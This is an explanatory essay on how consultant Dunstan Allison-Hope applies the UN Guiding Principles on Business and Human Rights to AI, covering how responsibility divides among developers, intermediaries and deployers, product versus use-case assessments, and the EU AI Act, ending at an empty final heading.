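# Dunstan Allison-Hope on human rights responsibilities across the AI value chain

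## Who is Dunstan Allison-Hope, and what standard does he apply to AI companies?

An AI product usually passes through several organisations before it affects anyone. Suppose one company (the developer) trains a face-recognition model, a second (an intermediary) builds it into a search tool for police forces, and a police force (the deployer) runs the tool on camera footage and arrests the wrong man. All three contributed to the arrest, but it is much less clear which of them should have prevented it and which owes the man anything now.

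Dunstan Allison-Hope, a consultant in business and human rights, has worked on questions like this for most of his career. He starts from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (UNGPs), which predate today's AI and set out what states and companies should do about the harm business does to people's rights.

### Career and writings

Allison-Hope joined the sustainability team of BT, the British telecommunications company, in 1999. He wrote BT's first four sustainability reports and set up its first supplier code of conduct. In 2004 he moved to BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), an organisation that advises member companies on social and environmental matters, where he stayed for 20 years. From 2006 to 2008 he co-facilitated the talks among companies, investors, civil society groups and academics that created the Global Network Initiative (GNI), whose principles cover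 freedom of expression and privacy. The GNI launched in October 2008, and he acted as its secretariat until it hired a director.

Most of what he knows about AI comes from human rights assessments. An assessment is a study, made at one time, of how a company, a product, a customer or a market affects people's rights. Allison-Hope (2024), in *25 Insights, 25 Years*, counts over 120 of them, mainly for technology companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon. Some covered a whole company, while others covered one product, such as facial recognition, or a decision to enter or leave a country. This work has given him a lot of exposure to how these companies make decisions. But many of the companies he writes about were his clients, and he built his practice on the standard he recommends, so his verdicts on how well it works deserve some caution.

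He left BSR in 2024, according to the timeline in the same paper, which he wrote that March as he was leaving "for the life of a freelancer". He left gradually. BSR's *Human Rights and the Future of Compliance with Dunstan Allison-Hope*, the page for a November 2023 podcast, already calls him a former vice president (though BSR may have revised the page later), and BSR still listed him as a senior advisor in April 2024. Sancroft's *Dunstan Allison-Hope*, a profile by a consultancy he advises, now describes him as independent and as a board member of the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against terrorist content online. Tech Policy Press' *Dunstan Allison-Hope*, a contributor page, lists his fields as technology, human rights and disclosure.

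BSR's *Dunstan Allison-Hope* lists well over a hundred pieces, from 2009 to May 2024. These bear most directly on responsibility for technology:

- *Four Priorities for the Tech Sector in Applying the New UN Guiding Principles* (July 2011)
- *Artificial Intelligence: A Rights-Based Blueprint for Business* (August 2018)
- *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights: We Need to Talk about the Use Phase* (May 2019)
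- *Human Rights Assessments in the Decisive Decade* (two posts, February 2020)
- *Responsible Product Use in the SaaS Sector* (July 2021), on software that customers rent over the internet
- *Applying the UNGPs to Technology: Our Point of View* (March 2022)
- *25 Insights, 25 Years* (March 2024)
- *Effective Engagement with Technology Companies* (May 2024)

He wrote much of this with colleagues, and BSR published it. Only *25 Insights* states that the views are his own and may differ from BSR's. He put it on his own website first, and BSR reposted it in April 2024.

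Allison-Hope's sustained work on AI begins with the 2018 blueprint, a set of three working papers with Mark Hodge. The two set out ten beliefs to govern the use of AI in the first paper, which Allison-Hope (2018) introduced on BSR's website. In *Paper 2*, Allison-Hope and Hodge (2018) argued for attention to the AI value chain, meaning all the organisations an AI system passes through, from data suppliers to users. BSR's *Paper 3* proposed five elements of due diligence for AI. The same line of work also produced an early "know your customer" proposal for sellers of AI.

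### The UN Guiding Principles

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles on 16 June 2011. They have three parts, which people in the field call pillars.

The first is the state's duty to protect people against abuse by third parties, including companies. Under the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), states must do this through policy, legislation, regulation and the courts. A state is not automatically responsible for a private company's abuses, but it may breach its own obligations if it fails to take appropriate steps against them. It keeps those obligations even if it pays a company to deliver a public service, which matters when a welfare office or police force buys AI.

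The second pillar is the corporate responsibility to respect human rights, which Allison-Hope mostly applies in his work on AI. The official commentary, which the non-profit Shift publishes online, describes this as a standard of conduct expected of every company, wherever it operates. The standard goes beyond compliance with national law and holds even where the local government is unable or unwilling to protect people. A company's "activities" include its omissions, and its "business relationships" include anyone in its value chain and any state body directly linked to its products. The responsibility of a company that sells face-recognition software therefore extends to a police force that buys it, though what the company must do about the police force is a separate question.

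The third is access to remedy. People whose rights a company has harmed should be able to get the harm put right through a court, a regulator or the company's own complaints procedure.

To meet its responsibility, a company carries out human rights due diligence, a repeating cycle of four steps. It assesses its actual and potential impacts on people, acts on what it finds, tracks whether the action worked, and reports on it. Allison-Hope has made 120 such assessments, but he has come to think that assessment matters less than the rest of the process. He says assessments date quickly. The product gains new functions, or a coup changes what a government might do with it, while the company is still checking its progress against recommendations that no longer fit. He gives generative AI as the perfect example.

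He wrote that in early 2024, before AI agents, systems that take actions as well as answer questions, were in wide use, and the point still holds. Yang (2026), in *Evolving Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments*, reports on a GNI meeting about due diligence for such agents. One speaker, Marlena Wisniak of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, observed that consent given at the outset may not cover what an agent looks up or does later. Agents also change as they accumulate memory and gain access to new tools, and her organisation concludes that due diligence has to continue through the system's whole life. The participants were working out how to apply the UNGPs to agents, and none of these problems required them to give up the UNGPs.

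The principles are not law. By their own terms, they create no new obligations under international law, and their commentary distinguishes the responsibility to respect human rights from legal liability, which national law mostly defines. They do have indirect force, because other instruments have incorporated them. Allison-Hope mentions the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies and the European Union's sustainability reporting standards, and the EU standards are binding on the companies they cover.

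### Cause, contribute, directly linked

How much a company must do about a harm depends on how it is involved. In a letter, the UN special representative who developed the principles distinguishes three kinds of involvement (Ruggie, 2016): a company can cause a harm, contribute to it, or be linked to it without having contributed. The distinction rests on Principle 13, which is reproduced in the Carter Center's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*. Under that principle, companies should avoid causing or contributing to harm through their own activities, and address it when it occurs. They should also "seek to prevent or mitigate" harm directly linked to their operations, products or services by a business relationship. Principles 19 and 22 set out what a company should do in each case.

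The clothing trade gives a simple example of all three. A factory owner who locks the fire exits causes the danger to his workers. Under Principle 19 he must stop, or prevent the harm if it has not yet happened, and under Principle 22 he must help put right any harm he has done.

Suppose a clothing brand doubles its order a week before delivery but keeps the original deadline, and the factory makes its staff work through the night. The brand contributes to the abuse because it made the night work likely, even though it did not demand it. It must end its own contribution, for instance by moving the deadline, and take part in remedying the harm. It must also use its leverage to reduce any harm that remains. Leverage is the ability to change the conduct of whoever is doing the harm, and a large buyer usually has a lot of it.

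Finally, suppose the brand places a reasonable order and the factory, in breach of its contract, passes the embroidery to a workshop that employs children. The brand did nothing to bring this about, but it is directly linked to the harm because the shirts are its product and a business relationship connects it to the workshop. It should use its leverage and, if it has too little, look for more, perhaps by joining other buyers or offering the factory help. If that fails, it should consider leaving, after weighing the severity of the abuse, its dependence on the supplier, and whether its departure would leave the children worse off. It does not have to provide remedy itself, though it may choose to.

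It therefore matters a lot whether a company contributed to a harm or is linked to it, because a company that contributed owes something to the victim, while one that is linked owes an effort to influence somebody else. The difference is very large for a business that sells a general-purpose product to thousands of customers.

A company that cannot deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe. The commentary defines severity by scale, scope and irremediable character, which Allison-Hope explains as how grave the harm is, how widespread, and how hard to make good. The wrongful arrest of one person may rank above a minor annoyance to a million, since nobody can give back the weeks spent in a cell. The principles allow small companies simpler procedures than large ones, but a small company whose product can do severe harm needs measures that match that severity.

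### Why human rights and not AI ethics

Many companies and institutes have written ethical principles specifically for AI, typically short lists of values such as fairness and transparency. Allison-Hope thinks this was largely unnecessary. In his experience, existing human rights instruments are "far outperforming newly created ethics-based approaches", and he concludes that modern technology needs no new framework.

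Allison-Hope's first argument is that the International Bill of Human Rights, which consists of the Universal Declaration of 1948 and two later covenants, gives an assessor a complete list to check a product against. A team that starts from fairness and transparency might test a workplace monitoring tool for racial bias but never ask whether a manager could use it to find out who is organising a union. The human rights list prompts that question because it includes the right to form a union. Allison-Hope says checking against the full list has turned up "surprises" countless times.

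Under the UNGPs, assessors should also pay particular attention to people at heightened risk of becoming vulnerable or marginalised. Allison-Hope finds this a useful corrective in an industry where companies tend to think about their first customers.

Rights can also conflict. For example, private messaging protects dissidents but also hides people who abuse children. Human rights law has tests for such cases, developed mainly to decide when a state may restrict a right. A restriction must follow a clear rule, serve a legitimate aim, be necessary (no milder measure would do) and be proportionate (the loss is in keeping with the gain). Allison-Hope says he and his colleagues found principles of this kind very practical when they assessed end-to-end encryption for Meta.

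Allison-Hope says the paper is based on experience alone, without research or interviews, so "outperforming" is a practitioner's judgement, and he offers no side-by-side trial to support it. His argument about completeness hardly needs one, because anyone can compare a company's list of AI values with the Universal Declaration and see what is missing. His argument about conflicts is weaker. Proportionality is the right test, but an assessor still has to decide how much privacy a given gain in child safety is worth, and two careful assessors can disagree.

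Allison-Hope concedes much of this. He writes that a human rights approach defines how a company should do business but does not always determine what business it should do. His example is whether developers should release generative AI models openly. People broadly agree on the human rights risks and benefits of each option but still disagree about which is better. He says the same of selling to law enforcement or the military. The concession is significant because it covers the face-recognition case. A company can use the standard to work out many of the conditions of a sale to the police, but the standard may not settle whether to make the sale at all.

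He also thinks the UNGPs are incomplete in one respect, and proposes a fourth pillar on the opportunity to promote human rights, partly because business leaders respond better to opportunities than to risks. He rules out offsetting harms with benefits. Under the existing commentary, too, good works do not make up for a failure to respect rights elsewhere.

In 2018, *Paper 3* stated that the UNGPs "offer a clear approach" for distinguishing the roles and responsibilities of different companies. By 2024 Allison-Hope was more guarded. In his most important admission for AI, he accepts that reasonable minds can reach different conclusions about a company's connection to harm when customers use a product in unintended ways, and about how responsibility divides among the companies in a complex value chain. The two statements are barely compatible, because the categories can be clear even when their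 application to a given company is not. Lawyers had already faced the same problem outside AI. Debevoise and Enodo's *Practical Definitions of Cause, Contribute, and Directly Linked* (2017), a discussion draft, aimed to give the three terms concrete meanings six years after the UN had endorsed them.

In the wrongful arrest, the police force caused the harm on almost any reading. The developer's role is harder to classify. If it knew that its model often confused certain faces and did not warn anyone, that omission counts as one of its activities, and the developer probably contributed to the harm. If it gave clear warnings and the police ignored them, it may only be linked to the harm, in which case the developer itself does not owe the man a remedy.

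## How does he divide responsibility among developers, intermediaries, deployers and users?

Allison-Hope thinks that people who work on technology and human rights spend too much time on the companies that develop AI and too little on the organisations that deploy it. He has argued this since 2018, and has become blunter as he has worked on more cases.

### The argument from 2018 to 2024

In the second of the 2018 papers, Allison-Hope and Hodge predicted that every industry would be "involved—and implicated" in whatever harm AI did to society. They expected discrimination and privacy problems in financial services. In health care, they expected AI to improve treatment but put patients' privacy and informed consent at risk. They wanted companies outside the technology industry to map the human rights risks of the AI they were adopting and to buy it responsibly. They also proposed that whole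 industries carry out joint assessments, so that each retailer or bank would not have to start from scratch.

A May 2019 post on the "use phase", which a Danish site republished as BSR's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2020), questioned spending most of the time with developers and gave a reason for shifting effort towards deployers. By then BSR had worked on facial recognition, algorithmic decisions and sentiment analysis, in settings including shops, personnel departments and national security. It repeatedly gave technology companies much the same advice: check the training data, refuse the riskiest customers and restrict use by contract. Most of these measures depend on influencing what others do, and however hard a developer tries, "there is no guarantee of success". In the language of the UNGPs, developers were contributing to harms or directly linked to them, while deployers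 might be causing them.

It isn't obvious how to divide responsibility between developers and deployers. A deployer may be the one causing the harm, but there are many deployers, and a developer that changes its product changes it for all of them.

By 2024 Allison-Hope was arguing that, for AI sold to businesses and governments, effort should be split about equally between developers and deployers. He thinks the field in practice gives about 90% to developers and 10% to deployers. In almost every assessment of such AI, he says, the retailers, banks, car manufacturers and governments using the technology were also making the key decisions, and he often wondered whether he was "engaging with the wrong company entirely". Developers often can't see what their customers are doing, typically for good reasons such as privacy controls.

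These figures are his impression, not measurements. He was also working mostly for technology companies, so the 90 may partly reflect his own client list. He writes in a heading that deployers have "as much influence" over human rights impacts as developers, but a footnote on the next page repeats the heading with "more" in place of "as much". The inconsistency may be left over from an earlier draft. It matters slightly, because if deployers have more influence, an even split needs some other justification.

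He draws four implications, including that deployers need much more scrutiny, and more help in understanding the risks, because they are already making decisions about monitoring employees, using customers' data and giving people access to essential services. He also says the field needs to learn how the risks differ between industries, and points to his colleagues' briefs on retail, mining and other extractive industries, financial services and healthcare. BSR's *Why every business needs to think about responsible AI* introduces these briefs.

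His third implication concerns intermediaries, meaning the resellers, distributors and systems integrators between developer and deployer. He thinks they are often uniquely placed to understand both how a product was built and how it will be used, yet hardly anyone studies them. However, he gives them none of his own hundred units.

Lastly, he wants governments to regulate the organisations that deploy technology as well as the companies that make it. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) gives examples of such rules. Portugal amended its labour code in 2023 to cover equal treatment in decisions employers base on algorithms, and New York City requires independent bias audits of AI systems that inform employment decisions.

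### Due diligence across the whole system

Almost all of Allison-Hope's assessments looked at one company at a time. He has come to think that companies should also carry out due diligence together, because the right remedy at one layer of the technology industry can do harm at another. If somebody posts a video inciting violence, the social media company can take down the video. An app store can only remove the whole app, and a telecoms operator may only be able to block the whole service, including for people who use it lawfully. Pressing all three to "act on harmful content" may therefore lead to a worse result than pressing only the social media company.

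The companies also know different things. A telecoms operator typically has hundreds of staff in a country and understands its politics but has little insight into what people are posting, while a social media company can see the posts but may have no staff there. Allison-Hope also asks what he has accomplished when he persuades a large company to turn down a customer and a smaller one supplies the same product with less oversight.

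BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) applies this kind of thinking to systems that produce text and images. J.Y. Hoh, Samone Nigam, Lindsey Andersen and Hannah Darnton wrote it, and they thank Allison-Hope, by then independent, among others for input. They divide the chain into data suppliers, developers of foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which others build), downstream developers who make products from those models, deployers, and individual users. To stop a chatbot producing hate speech, they say, one company may have to clean the training data, another retrain the model and a third improve the product's filters.

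The developer of a foundation model can't fix every problem at the source, because it doesn't know what most of its customers will build and because content that is harmful in one setting may be needed in another. A model that refused all discussion of suicide would be useless to a crisis line. BSR counts integrators as downstream developers, but a reseller that only passes on licences has no obvious place in the five groups. This gives some support to Allison-Hope's complaint that intermediaries get overlooked.

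### Who is responsible when a shop misuses emotion analysis?

An invented case shows how the categories work along a chain. A developer sells a model that estimates from a voice recording whether the speaker is angry, bored or pleased, and advertises it as a way to find dissatisfied customers. The developer warns in the manual that the scores are unreliable for some accents, and forbids use on employees in the contract. A systems integrator builds the model into a retail chain's telephone system. The retailer's managers realise they can score their own staff on the same recordings and start giving written warnings to anyone who sounds irritated. A woman whose accent the model misreads gets three warnings and loses her job.

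The retailer caused this harm. Its managers were acting for it, so it must stop the practice and put things right with her, for instance by withdrawing the warnings and offering her the job back.

On these facts, the developer is directly linked to the harm. The integrator's role doesn't change that, since the UNGPs cover relationships throughout the value chain. Debevoise and Enodo's 2017 draft discusses a similar case, in which a drug company supplies a painkiller with clear and accurate information and a pharmacy repackages it for poor customers without that information. They conclude that the drug company did not contribute to the harm, though it may be linked to it. The AI developer should likewise use its leverage, perhaps by threatening to end the licence, but it doesn't itself owe the woman a remedy.

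The integrator's responsibility depends on what it did. If it passed on the manual and set the system up to score customers only, it is linked to the harm. If it left out the warning about accents, it did what the pharmacy did and contributed to the harm. It also contributed if it switched on staff scores at the managers' request. It may have been the only company to see both the manual and that request, which illustrates why Allison-Hope wants more attention paid to intermediaries.

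If the developer added a screen that ranks employees by "attitude" and marks the lowest for disciplinary action, it would contribute to the harm. Debevoise and Enodo reach the same conclusion about a clothing company that encourages a supplier to threaten union members, because the encouragement makes the threat more likely, even though the supplier still has to carry it out. The retailer's managers would still have to issue the warnings, so the retailer would still cause the harm.

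As in the wrongful arrest, warnings affect the developer's responsibility. The developer contributed to the harm if it knew about the problem with accents and left it out of the manual, but it is still only linked to the harm if it gave the warning and the retailer ignored it.

Known misuse is the hardest case, because it is unclear whether the developer has moved from "linked" to "contributing". Suppose a trade union sends the developer proof that this retailer and two others are disciplining staff on the basis of the scores. The developer renews all three licences without changing the product or the contract, which still forbids this use.

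Debevoise and Enodo propose that a company contributes to a harm if it materially increases the risk of that specific harm, even if its conduct alone would not be enough to cause it. Making a legitimate activity easier doesn't count if the customer could reasonably have carried it on without the harm. They also think it doesn't matter what the company knew. In their example, an oil project draws migrants into a region, and violent crime then rises. The oil company has not contributed to the violence if the region was peaceful and well governed, but it has if the region was just out of a war, because there the violence was strongly correlated with the influx. By that reasoning, our developer contributes if disciplining staff has become the usual result of selling the model to retailers, and the union's letter matters only as evidence of this.

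A draft of the OECD's due diligence guidance, which Debevoise and Enodo quote, would give the letter more weight. Under the draft, a company commits an omission if it fails to take action that due diligence showed, or would have shown, was needed to prevent a harm. Debevoise and Enodo object that this could make a powerful company responsible for any harm it was able to prevent. They also find it circular, because a company would have to know which harms it was involved in before it could plan its due diligence, but would be involved in any harm its due diligence missed.

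Within a month, Ruggie (2017) rejected the key terms of the draft's test in *John Ruggie clarifies key terms of UN Guiding Principles*. He wrote that the UNGPs provide no basis for using "materially increases" the risk as a test of cause, or "benefits" as a test of being linked. He also rejected a group of banks' attempt to measure involvement by "proximity" to the harm. Because he had developed the principles, his objections are a strong reason not to treat the draft as an authority on what they mean, though its worked cases are still useful for thinking through an example. BSR's 2025 assessment uses a different phrase, under which a company can contribute by "enabling or incentivizing" others to cause harm. Taken literally, "enabling" covers almost every sale, so some limit like the one in the draft seems necessary.

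In the union's case, the developer probably contributes to the harm. The worry about powerful companies having to prevent every harm within their reach matters little here, because the developer is selling a tool to customers it knows are misusing it. But reasonable assessors could disagree about whether the developer contributes, and the woman's claim on it depends on that.

English law limits developers' liability in a similar way. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how the law applies to new technology, thinks a developer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer should have prevented the misuse, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*. The taskforce also expects companies to keep allocating AI risk between themselves mainly through contracts, according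 to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*. The developer's contract may therefore decide whether the developer or the retailer bears a loss, but it can't change what either of them should do for the woman under the UNGPs.

### Individual users

The UNGPs address states and businesses, so they assign no duties to a private person who uses AI. In the example, the managers are users and the woman is not. The managers use the system as part of their jobs, and the retailer is responsible for how they use it.

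No company employs the teenager who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate, so what he owes her is a question for criminal and civil law. The state has a duty to protect her under the first pillar of the UNGPs. The company that offers the tool also has its own responsibility, since BSR's 2025 assessment counts users among a company's business relationships. If the company built the tool to undress people in photographs, it has contributed to the harm, by the same reasoning that applied to the screen that ranked employees. BSR's assessment includes individual users as the last part of its chain but has no section of recommendations for them, an omission that seems right for guidance based on the UNGPs. In effect, the guidance divides responsibility among developers, intermediaries and deployers, and leaves individual users to the law.

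### The UK Parliament's objection

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, makes nearly the opposite complaint to Allison-Hope's in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). After taking over 70 written submissions and holding ten evidence sessions, it concluded that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful, have fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify risks or prevent harm. It says responsibility should sit with those best able to prevent the harm. One of its examples is AI that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause, much like the system in our shop.

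The Joint Committee on Human Rights also thinks UK law already falls mainly on deployers. In its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee says that the laws that could apply to AI apply mostly when it is deployed, and that regulators have no power to test a system before release. If that's right, the UK already does much of what Allison-Hope asks for in his fourth implication, and the committee thinks the result is unfair.

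A 2025 report by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights offers some support to both sides. It covers states and businesses that buy AI without developing it, the organisations Allison-Hope thinks people neglect. The group says they are responsible for respecting human rights even when a third party built the system, and it found that many businesses are still at an early stage of identifying their impacts. But it also describes public buyers who know much less than their suppliers and have little time to question suppliers' claims. Small firms often lack the expertise to understand what they have bought, and the group warns about accountability being "passed down the value chain".

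Deployers can also deny responsibility. Spain's national football league was fined for allegedly failing to assess data protection before it introduced biometric checks in stadiums. The league replied that it wasn't responsible for processing the biometric data.

Part of the disagreement is about which deployers people have in mind. Allison-Hope names banks, car manufacturers and governments, which have considerable power, while the committee is thinking of organisations with less power than their suppliers. Who can best prevent a harm also depends on the harm. Only the developer can do much about a model that misreads accents, but the retailer can immediately stop using the scores to discipline people, at almost no cost. BSR's 2025 assessment likewise says that deployers are better placed to notice risks because they are closest to the use, but may lack the information or resources for a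 technical fix.

Allison-Hope's texts also support a more direct reply, that one company's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. In 2024 he wrote that technology companies hold a lot of responsibility for the harm their products do, and added "don't quote me as saying otherwise!" The 2019 post has a similar disclaimer. Under the UNGPs, a developer that contributed to a harm is no less responsible for its contribution because a retailer caused the harm. The committee's proposals fit this view better than its summary does, because they would place due diligence duties on everyone in the supply chain, graded by role and by the gravity of the risk.

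It would also go further than either of them for the riskiest systems. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee wants to ban AI for "emotional inference" and to require prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. A ban could take our developer's product off the market, depending on how Parliament defined it. None of this is law, and the government let its deadline for responding pass without making any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

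### What happens when attention is limited?

The reply works for responsibility but not for effort, which is what the hundred units measure. Moving from a 90/10 split to a 50/50 split would take 40 units from developers, more than two fifths of the scrutiny they now get. The field would need 180 units to give deployers the same scrutiny developers now get without taking any away from developers.

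Some of the extra resources could come from deployers and regulators. Banks and retailers can pay for their own due diligence, and data protection authorities already have staff who deal with deployers. In 2022, for example, the Danish authority suspended one municipality's use of Google's laptops and software in its primary schools because of the risk to pupils' personal data. The industry-wide assessments that Allison-Hope and Hodge proposed in 2018 would also save money, since one good study of emotion analysis in shops could serve every retailer.

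But a regulator with a small staff still has to choose. Only a few large companies design and develop AI, as the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights notes, while an enormous number of organisations use it. An inspector who gets the developer to correct the accent problem helps the staff of every customer, not just those of one retailer. That correction would only make the disciplinary scores more accurate, however. If it is wrong to judge workers by their tone of voice at all, somebody has to deal with the retailers or stop the developer from selling to them for this purpose.

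A single ratio for dividing effort across all AI is hard to defend. Effort should depend on the source of the harm and the gaps in existing oversight, which vary from place to place. According to the committee, UK law already applies mostly to deployers, while developers work with the government's AI Security Institute only voluntarily. A UK regulator should therefore probably direct any additional effort at developers. Allison-Hope's advice to talk to the retailers still seems sound for a human rights consultant whose clients are nearly all technology companies.

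## Should a human rights assessment examine the AI product or each of its uses?

Suppose a company sells an AI model that summarises long documents. A hospital uses it on patients' notes, and an immigration office uses it on transcripts of asylum interviews. Anyone assessing how the model affects people's rights has to decide whether to study the model itself or its uses.

A product assessment covers what a system can do and how its developer designed it. The assessor might find that the model leaves out more details when summarizing Pashto transcripts than English ones. This is useful because the developer can correct the fault once for every customer. But she wouldn't learn that officials at the immigration office have stopped reading the transcripts and now decide cases from the summaries.

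A use-case assessment covers who uses the system, on whom and where. An assessor in the immigration office would soon notice that the transcripts go unread and that applicants can't correct the summaries because they never see them. But she couldn't retrain the model, and she might blame the interpreters for the missing details. She would also have no reason to visit the hospital, where the same fault could drop a drug allergy from a Pashto speaker's notes.

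BSR advises companies to assess both the product and its uses. In *Human Rights Due Diligence of Products and Services* (2021), it told them to consider together a product's purpose, its users, the harm that might follow and the company's part in that harm. This works for a product with a few known uses, but a general-purpose model has far more, and many of them don't exist yet when the developer decides whether to release it. Allison-Hope acknowledged in the first part of BSR's *Human Rights Assessments in the Decisive Decade* that assessors often don't know for certain who will use a product, how or where. He added that the problem grows the earlier in research and design the assessment takes place. But an early assessment can also change the design most easily.

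### The 2022 submission

In 2022 BSR made a submission to a UN consultation on how the UNGPs apply to technology companies. In a summary for BSR, Allison-Hope and five colleagues warned against a "one-size-fits-all" approach. BSR had by then carried out around 100 assessments of countries, products, customers and company decisions. The six colleagues thought the format should suit the engineers, product managers or sales staff who have to act on the result. They also wrote that a product's design is hard to assess apart from its real-life application because users do a lot to shape its impact.

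They wanted more engagement with people who never use a product but can still be harmed by it, as when hate speech on social media leads to harm offline. The asylum applicant is in the same position, since he never uses the summariser. A developer that consults only its users will miss him, and it can hardly look for him until it knows that immigration offices are buying the product. This seems a good reason to study uses as well as the model.

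The six also objected to laws that classify certain technologies in advance as high or low risk, including the EU's AI Act, which was then a proposal. They wanted governments to reinforce the message that any human right may be relevant to a technology company and that due diligence is essential.

### How well does the objection fit the EU AI Act?

The Act mostly classifies uses, so the objection fits it less well than one might expect. Under *Article 6*, as the European Commission publishes it, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body has to check before sale. It is also high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in an annex, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The same language model could therefore be high-risk when it ranks job applicants but not when it drafts advertisements.

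A system with a listed use is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. This exception never applies to systems that profile people, but it could be misapplied to the summariser. Asylum decisions are on the list, but the developer could argue that a summary merely prepares for an official's decision. That is how the system was designed to be used, but in an office where nobody reads the transcripts, the summary does more than prepare for the decision.

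Classification depends on the "intended purpose", meaning the use that the developer describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that is presented as broadly applicable, even with no particular use described, would count as high-risk unless the developer consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the company's marketing promotes them. A customer who uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose may also take on the developer's legal duties. The guidelines aren't binding, but this approach is sensible because nobody can list every use, and it only requires the developer to credibly exclude the high-risk ones or accept the duties that come with them.

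Part of the objection still holds, because lawmakers drew up the list in advance, and a harmful use that isn't on it brings no high-risk duties, however severe the harm. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add to it, but additions take time. But a law that put equal duties on every AI system would burden the makers of spelling checkers for little benefit. The list is a reasonable legal minimum, and the UNGPs cover uses that aren't on it.

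*Article 27* also requires some deployers to carry out an assessment very close to a use-case assessment before they first use a system from the list. They must describe how they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, how it might harm them, who will oversee it and how people can complain. They must send the results to a regulator and update the information when it goes out of date. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services (*Recital 96* gives education, healthcare and housing as examples), and deployers that use AI for certain credit and insurance decisions. A supermarket chain that ranks job applicants with AI is using a high-risk system but has no duty to assess it under this article. Deployers may also rely on the developer's assessment "in similar cases", and if they do so too readily, a study of the product will replace a study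 of the use.

None of this applies yet. The National Law Review reported that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for listed uses from August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the new dates cover deployers' duties as well as developers'. It is therefore too early to judge how well Article 27 works.

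### Google's celebrity recognition service

The best published example of an assessment that covered both product and use is BSR's 2019 assessment of a Google service, which Google commissioned before launch. The service lets media companies search their footage for famous people by matching faces in each frame against a database of licensed images. BSR published a four-page summary, the *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019), and Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee (2019) announced the results in *Google's Human Rights by Design*.

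BSR's first concern was that there is no agreed definition of a celebrity, so children might end up in the database. It was also concerned about consent, because several companies may hold the records of what a performer agreed to. BSR argued that celebrities can be vulnerable, particularly when fame combines with factors such as their race, sexuality or political beliefs, and that somebody could use labelled images to produce fake or hateful content about them. The severity of the risk depended on the footage, with mainstream films seeming much safer than news or closed-circuit television.

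Google limited both what the service could do and who could buy it. Barnes and Schwartz (2019), in *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers*, described a fixed list of thousands of people, such as actors and athletes who make their living by voluntarily appearing on screen. Celebrities could ask to be removed, and customers couldn't add anyone. Customers had to be established media or entertainment companies or their partners, pass a manual review, and search only professionally produced material.

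A study of uses alone would have covered film studios and broadcasters and probably found little to worry about. It could easily have missed the questions of who belongs in the database and whether customers can extend it. The second question matters a lot because a customer who can add names has a general face-recognition tool. Studying only the product would have given assessors no reason to distinguish a feature film from a security camera. It would also have missed BSR's prediction that governments, once they know broadcasters can find a given person in their archives, may demand that broadcasters blur or remove footage of politically active celebrities, or hand over data about where those people have been.

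The assessment had gaps on both the product and its uses. BSR warned that a service like this may recognise people of some races more accurately than others, but it didn't review Google's performance data, which went through a separate process. Google also had little insight into what customers did after the sale, so BSR recommended regular feedback sessions and training for them. In its summary, BSR reported what Google intended to do about the database, the opt-out, the contract terms and the vetting of customers, but reported no such intention for the feedback or the training. The feedback was the best chance of finding out whether the other limits worked.

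In the second part of *Human Rights Assessments in the Decisive Decade* (2020), Allison-Hope called this one of the best examples he had seen of building human rights into a product's design. It was also a fairly easy case, because Google could sell celebrity recognition to one industry and still have a product. The developer of a general-purpose model can't restrict it to one industry without losing most of its usefulness.

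### Continuing due diligence and a register of risks

For products like that, Allison-Hope would rather have a company keep assessing them than commission one very thorough study. In 2020 he noted that channels for reporting misuse seemed underdeveloped outside social media. He is also struck by how little assessments cover, aside from the problem that they go out of date. His 120 assessments are very few compared with the products and markets that nobody has assessed.

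Allison-Hope's main example is generative AI, where the technology, its uses and its settings all keep changing. A developer that continues its due diligence has less need to choose between assessing the product and assessing each use. It can assess the summariser before release, assess its use in hospitals when the first hospital signs up, and reopen the product assessment if the hospital reports that summaries leave out allergies. Allison-Hope recommends risk registers that companies review every year, though that seems slow for software that changes every few months. He also recommends regular engagement with the people affected and training for staff outside the human rights team. He suspects that some of his most lasting influence came from training.

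He also wants companies to publish a register of risks to people, modelled on the risk factors section of the Form 10-K, the annual report that US-listed companies file with the securities regulator. In that section, a company lists what might go wrong for the business, with a paragraph or two on each item. Allison-Hope hopes that by about 2034 companies will list risks to people in exactly the same format. One of his sample entries is "terrorist and violent extremist content may be available on our social media platforms". He says companies now often publish their human rights policies but rarely their human rights risks, probably because they fear bad press and their competitors don't publish theirs either. The 10-K attracts hardly any press coverage, since every company has to file one.

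The proposal is good, but its value depends on how specific the entries are. The asylum applicant would learn nothing from "Our product may affect privacy," but his lawyer would know what to ask after reading "Officials may decide asylum cases from our summaries without reading the transcript." Such a specific entry would also make it very hard for the developer to claim later that it hadn't foreseen the problem, so companies will probably prefer the vague version unless a regulator objects.

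### Near-term harm and long-term risk

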